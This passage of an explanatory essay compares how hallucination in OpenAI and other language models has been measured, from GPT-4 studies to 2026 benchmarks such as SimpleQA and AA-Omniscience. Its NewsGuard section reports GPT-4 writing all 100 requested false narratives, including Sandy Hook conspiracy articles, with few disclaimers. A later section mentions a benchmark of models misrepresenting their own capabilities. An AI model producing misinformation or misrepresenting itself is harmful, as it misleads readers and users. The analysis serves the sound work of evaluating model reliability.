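The tests so far concern open-domain hallucination. The software company Vectara tested the closed-domain kind, where OpenAI reported a gain of 29 points. It gave models short documents to summarise and used its own detection model to estimate how often the summaries contained information that the documents did not support. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) listed this rate as 3.5% of summaries for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 3.0% for GPT-4 on November 1, 2023.

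A difference of half a point is too small to establish that GPT-4 was better, especially since automatic detectors make mistakes. But it does not contradict OpenAI's figure. GPT-3.5 must have failed at least 29% of OpenAI's closed-domain test for GPT-4 to gain 29 points, so that test was far harder than Vectara's. Together, the two results suggest that GPT-4's improvement mattered mostly on difficult material and would have been hard to notice in routine summaries.

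GPT-4 did worse in one test, in which researchers had the models write summaries that each covered several academic papers. They estimated an average of 0.84 hallucinations per summary for GPT-4 and 0.62 for a version of ChatGPT. Because these are counts per summary, a model that writes more has more chances to make an error, as with the biographies.

### NewsGuard's opposite result

NewsGuard published the best-known challenge to OpenAI's claim one week after the launch. Arvanitis and colleagues took 100 false stories from NewsGuard's database, including the claim that the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting was staged, and asked the chatbots to write about them. ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 produced 80 of the false narratives in January 2023, and GPT-4 produced all 100 in March when given the same prompts. GPT-4 also included disclaimers in only 23 responses, compared with 51 for GPT-3.5.

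These numbers mostly measure whether a chatbot will write misinformation when told to, so they contradict OpenAI's claim less than they seem to. In the Sandy Hook prompt, NewsGuard asked for an article from the point of view of a conspiracy theorist and told the chatbot to leave out any evidence against the theory. A model that complies is following an instruction to write something false, not making a mistake about what happened. To find out whether GPT-4 would present the story as true to someone who wanted to know, NewsGuard would have had to ask whether the shooting was staged. None of its published prompts was a neutral question like that.

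Greater knowledge can even raise the number of convincing falsehoods in such a test, because real details make an invented story more persuasive. GPT-4's Sandy Hook article named the gunman's rifle and the father of one of the victims, while GPT-3.5's was vaguer and about half as long.

Axios' *GPT-4 readily spouts misinformation, study finds* reported that GPT-4 was more likely to spread misinformation "when prompted". NewsGuard's own headline omitted that necessary qualification, saying that the new tool "Produces Misinformation More Frequently". Axios also noted that Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, backed NewsGuard, so NewsGuard had no obvious commercial reason to make GPT-4 look bad.

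The experiment is still good evidence about safeguards. OpenAI had advertised GPT-4 as 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, yet GPT-4 wrote all 20 of the stories that GPT-3.5 had refused to write. Its training against harmful requests evidently did not cover this kind of propaganda. The missing disclaimers also matter, because people who later come across such an article see the false information without the prompt that requested it.

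As with OpenAI's test, outsiders cannot repeat all of NewsGuard's test, because its database is proprietary. But NewsGuard published its scoring rule and five sample prompts with the full responses. The rule counted a response as misinformation even if the chatbot went on to debunk the claim, so GPT-3.5's score of 80 includes responses that ended with a correction.

### The results side by side

The table below gives error rates, so lower is better. The last column shows the share of GPT-3.5's errors that GPT-4 avoided, and the last row repeats the earlier estimate for OpenAI's internal test. The table leaves out NewsGuard's experiment, which did not measure accuracy.

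| Task | GPT-3.5 error | GPT-4 error | Gap in points | Relative fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake medical journal references (Chen and Chen) | 98.1% | 20.6% | 77.5 | 79% |
| Fabricated works in student-style papers (Walters and Wilder) | 55% | 18% | 37 | 67% |
| Errors in references to real works (Walters and Wilder) | 43% | 24% | 19 | 44% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (Zheng and colleagues) | 42.6% | 20.5% | 22.1 | 52% |
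| MMLU exam questions (Zheng and colleagues) | 33.4% | 16.3% | 17.1 | 51% |
| Questions about US federal court cases (*Large Legal Fictions*) | 69% | 58% | 11 | 16% |
| TriviaQA (Zheng and colleagues) | 16.8% | 7.7% | 9.1 | 54% |
| Natural Questions (Zheng and colleagues) | 60.4% | 51.6% | 8.8 | 15% |
| WebQuestions (Zheng and colleagues) | 47.0% | 39.7% | 7.3 | 16% |
| Biographies, ChatGPT as grader (Min and colleagues) | 28.4% | 26.9% | 1.5 | 5% |
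| Biographies, LLaMA-based grader (Min and colleagues) | 39.6% | 40.1% | −0.5 | Rise of 1% |
| Short summaries (Vectara) | 3.5% | 3.0% | 0.5 | 14% |
| OpenAI's internal test (estimate) | 52.5% | 33.5% | 19 | 36% |

GPT-4 did better in eleven of the twelve independent rows, and the models were nearly equal in the other. This strongly supports the direction of OpenAI's claim, even though several rows come from the same study. The rows are weaker evidence for the size of the improvement, because OpenAI's estimated 36% falls well inside their range but so would almost any figure up to 79%.

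A matching gap is also weak evidence by itself. Walters and Wilder found a difference of exactly 19 points in how often real references contained errors, a measure unrelated to OpenAI's nine categories. These researchers all used different questions and graders instead of rerunning OpenAI's test, and those who used the ChatGPT website tested whichever version OpenAI was running at the time.

The type of task seems to explain much of the variation. GPT-4 improved most on tasks where GPT-3.5 had made up many references, and it also improved clearly on exams and on questions built around misconceptions. Its accuracy per claim improved least when the task didn't set the length of the answer. A plausible reason is that GPT-4's greater knowledge led it to make more claims, including some it was less likely to get right, so its share of errors stayed about the same.

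## How is hallucination measured now, and what do the results show?

Unlike OpenAI's nine-category chart, newer factuality tests usually count wrong answers separately from questions the model declines to answer. By these measures, OpenAI's models have mostly improved since GPT-4, though the models it released in April 2025 did worse than their predecessor. The leading models of late 2026 differ widely in how often they guess.

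### SimpleQA, a public test built against GPT-4

OpenAI published its own factuality test, SimpleQA, in 2024. It has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, explained how they collected the questions:

1. A paid trainer wrote a question with a single answer that would not change over time, and linked to a web page supporting it.
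2. The trainer read answers from four OpenAI models and kept the question only if at least one of them was wrong.
3. A second trainer answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer. The researchers dropped it if the two disagreed.

All four models were versions of GPT-4 for most of the collection, until the researchers replaced one with GPT-3.5 towards the end to make the questions slightly easier. SimpleQA therefore has the selection effect described earlier, this time working against GPT-4. The filter was fairly mild, since a question could be kept even if three of the four models answered it correctly. Anthropic's models also scored low, so the questions seem to be hard in general.

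To check the test itself, Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 of the questions to a third trainer and examined the disagreements. They estimated that about 3% of the questions were flawed.

A ChatGPT model grades each answer. It marks an answer correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, and incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if the contradiction is hedged. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. The researchers read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two of the grades.

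| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% |

GPT-4o's accuracy is 9 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but GPT-4o also gave far more wrong answers because it almost never declined to answer. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet did answer, it was right about 44% of the time, compared with about 39% for GPT-4o.

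SimpleQA provides little evidence about the accuracy of longer answers, as Wei and colleagues acknowledged. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) proposes studying the connection between short and long answers by asking a model five short questions separately, then all five in one query, and comparing the answers.

### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

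OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025) argues that models keep hallucinating partly because most tests reward guessing. Its example is a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. If the model guesses September 10, it has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" scores zero. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses would get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong. A test that counts only correct answers would rank it above one that always says "I don't know".

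OpenAI illustrated the problem with SimpleQA results for two of its smaller models. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model scored slightly higher on accuracy but made almost three times as many errors.

The remedy OpenAI proposed is to penalise a wrong answer more than an abstention. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs *p* points. A model that is right with probability *c* can expect this score from answering:

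expected score = *c* − *p*(1 − *c*)

A model should answer only if its confidence, *c*, is greater than *p* ÷ (1 + *p*), where *p* is the penalty for a wrong answer. It should therefore be more than 50% sure when the penalty is 1 point, and more than 90% sure when the penalty is 9 points. Without a penalty, o4-mini scores higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but with a penalty of 1 point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

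Deducting points for wrong answers is an old idea. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the research paper behind the post, calls for changing how established benchmarks are scored instead of adding more hallucination tests. Its argument about incentives is persuasive, but it doesn't show how much hallucination the scoring causes. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking-mini to decline to answer half of the SimpleQA questions while accuracy still dominated the leaderboards, so developers can evidently resist the incentive.

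The criticism also applies to OpenAI's 2023 chart, which reported only accuracy. The fall in wrong answers equals the 19-point gain in accuracy plus any rise, or minus any drop, in the share of questions declined. Suppose GPT-3.5 had declined 10% of the questions and GPT-4 only 2%. Wrong answers would then have fallen by 11 points. If the two rates were reversed, they would have fallen by 27 points.

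### The reversal of April 2025

On April 16, 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Both hallucinated more than the earlier reasoning model o1 on PersonQA, OpenAI's internal test of publicly available facts about people. OpenAI reported the first two rows below in the models' system card, and the other two are calculated from those, assuming both rates are shares of all questions.

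| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Remainder, presumably declined | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong share of attempted answers | 25% | 36% | 57% |

For o1, accuracy and errors on PersonQA add up to only 63%. If PersonQA measured accuracy only on attempted answers, as the system card describes, they should add up to about 100%.

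OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less knowledge about the world. It attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall, and therefore more correct and more incorrect ones. This fits the numbers, since out of every 100 questions, o3 attempted about 29 more than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. A larger share of o3's answers were also wrong, but that could have the same cause, since the questions o1 declined were probably harder. OpenAI said more research was needed to understand the results.

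The reversal was smaller on SimpleQA, where the hallucination rate was 44% for o1, 51% for o3 and 79% for o4-mini. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found the rise on PersonQA interesting but doubted that it justified dozens of headlines. He also noted that OpenAI did not seem to have shared further details of the test. Outsiders therefore can't check the result, although OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate a finding that made its new models look worse.

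### Ordinary ChatGPT questions, with web access

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI measured errors on real requests from ChatGPT users, with web search available to the models. It compared two versions of GPT-5, the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking and the faster gpt-5-main, with o3 and GPT-4o. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Model | Incorrect share of claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response | Incorrect claims per response (estimate) |
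|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |

These results are more informative than a single accuracy score because they also show how many claims each model made. A model could reduce its errors by making fewer claims, but gpt-5-thinking made nearly as many correct claims per response as o3 and less than a third as many incorrect ones. gpt-5-main improved less over GPT-4o and made 13% fewer correct claims.

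The size of the gain also depends on what OpenAI counts. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of claims that were incorrect fell by 65%, while the share of responses with a major incorrect claim fell by 78%.

The chart does not show how OpenAI graded the claims. According to the website Aigazine, OpenAI used an AI model with web access to grade a similar test of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. OpenAI probably graded GPT-5 in much the same way. Such a grader can look up recent facts, but it can also miss errors or rely on a bad source.

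The same generation of models has much higher hallucination rates on difficult questions. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 49% for a GPT-5 version from August 2025 and 52% for one from October.

### OpenAI's claims from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI has continued to advertise relative gains. It said that GPT-5.2 Thinking produced responses with errors 30% less often than GPT-5.1 Thinking on a set of ChatGPT queries, AI News reported. Aigazine listed absolute rates from the system card and put the size of the test at thousands of prompts:

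| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

On these figures, GPT-5.1 was less accurate than GPT-5, which made it an easier baseline for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's share of responses with a major error was 34% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 21% lower than GPT-5's.

The rates for GPT-5 Thinking also differ from those OpenAI published in August. Its share of incorrect claims fell from 4.5% in August to 1.1% in December, while its share of responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grading or the model between the two tests.

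In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model. The headline claim was that it made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance, as an AI agent called FRED reported in *OpenAI Just Fixed ChatGPT's Biggest Problem. Here's Why It Matters*. The baseline was presumably GPT-5.3 Instant, the model it replaced. Like the 40% figure from 2023, the 52.5% figure doesn't show how many errors remain.

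When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it gave absolute rates on an "internal hallucination benchmark" of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts this benchmark under alignment in its table and says in the text that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. That is close to the ratio of the two scores, 2.9, so the benchmark very likely measures what the model says about itself. It probably does not measure factual accuracy in the usual sense, such as whether the model gets the date of a treaty right.

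OpenAI also changed these numbers on launch day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the post to show that OpenAI had lowered Astra's rate from 4.2% to 2% and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%, then restored the original figures. The temporary numbers raised Astra's relative improvement from 66% to 79%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to report its best estimate. A few percentage points is a large variation when the rate itself is about 4%. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gave barely any details of the benchmark and omitted even the number of test items.

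OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a separate test of errors about the world. The test uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, and measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI reports that Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than Sol, but the results appear only in a chart, and the text gives neither a rate nor the number of conversations. OpenAI warned that error rates on this test should be much higher than in normal use.

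This test closely resembles the open-domain test of 2023, which also began with data flagged as not factual. It probably favours the new model for the same reason, especially when it measures whether the model repeats an older model's error. OpenAI has kept using the test, including on its October model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and the test also appears in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

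Factuality was less prominent in the November launch of GPT-6.2 Astra. The section headings of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* cover professional work, computer use, coding, cybersecurity and safety, but not factuality or hallucination.

### AA-Omniscience and the current models

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs an independent test of how often models guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system writes the questions from authoritative sources and removes those that are ambiguous or too easy. The models have no web access and are told to answer only if confident. Another AI model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

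The test's hallucination rate has an unusual denominator:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

This measure excludes correct answers. It shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so it reflects how readily the model guesses more than how often it is wrong overall.

The latest hallucination rates vary widely. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting at which it does the most reasoning. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The effort settings differ, so the comparison is not entirely even, but the gap between 59% and 4% is too large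 to dismiss for that reason.

A high rate does not necessarily mean many wrong answers. Consider two invented models that each answer 100 questions:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 4% |
| Model B | 20 | 8 | 72 | 10% | 8% |

Model A has eight times the hallucination rate of Model B but gives half as many wrong answers, because there are few questions it can't answer correctly.

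Real models show the same effect on a smaller scale. GPT-5.4 had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gave fewer wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues reported 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate for GPT-5 at high effort, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly (81% of the 61% it didn't answer correctly). Aigazine later reported about 50% accuracy and a hallucination rate of nearly 89% for GPT-5.4, or about 45% wrong overall.

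For GPT-6.2 Astra, a rate of 59% would mean it answered about 30% of all questions wrongly if its accuracy were 50%, but only 12% if its accuracy were 80%. A low rate is easier to interpret, because Gemini 4 Argon can't have answered more than 4% of all questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy. But a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so Gemini 4 Argon could still be of little use if it declined most of them.

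Other tests use different denominators. *KGHaluBench* (2026) includes a rate that excludes only declined questions. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 10% of all questions, 14% of those it attempted and 25% on AA-Omniscience's measure. Vectara's leaderboard counts summaries instead of questions, and OpenAI's production-traffic test counts both claims and responses.

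### Why the figures do not form a trend

The 2023 result can't be validly compared with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra or the 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, because the three percentages measure different things. GPT-4 failed an estimated 33.5% of OpenAI's internal test, which is a share of adversarial questions and may include some that GPT-4 declined. The 59% leaves out every question that Astra answered correctly. The 4.5% is a share of individual claims in ordinary conversations, where the model could search the web. Comparing GPT-4's figure with Astra's would make hallucination seem to have nearly doubled, and comparing it with gpt-5-thinking's would make it seem to have fallen by 87%.

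The relative gains also cannot be multiplied together. OpenAI measured each gain on different questions and against a different earlier model, sometimes counting claims and sometimes whole responses. A 30% improvement followed by a 52.5% improvement would amount to a 67% improvement only if both applied to the same errors.

Measuring a trend requires testing old and new models on the same questions under the same rules. SimpleQA comes closest, because its questions are public and OpenAI has used them repeatedly. The share of wrong answers was 61% for GPT-4o in 2024, 51% for o3 in April 2025 and 49% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5. This suggests a modest improvement on difficult questions, although o1 had already reached 44% before o3 was released. These results don't include the original GPT-4, and they may overstate the progress because the trainers chose questions meant to be hard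 for versions of GPT-4.
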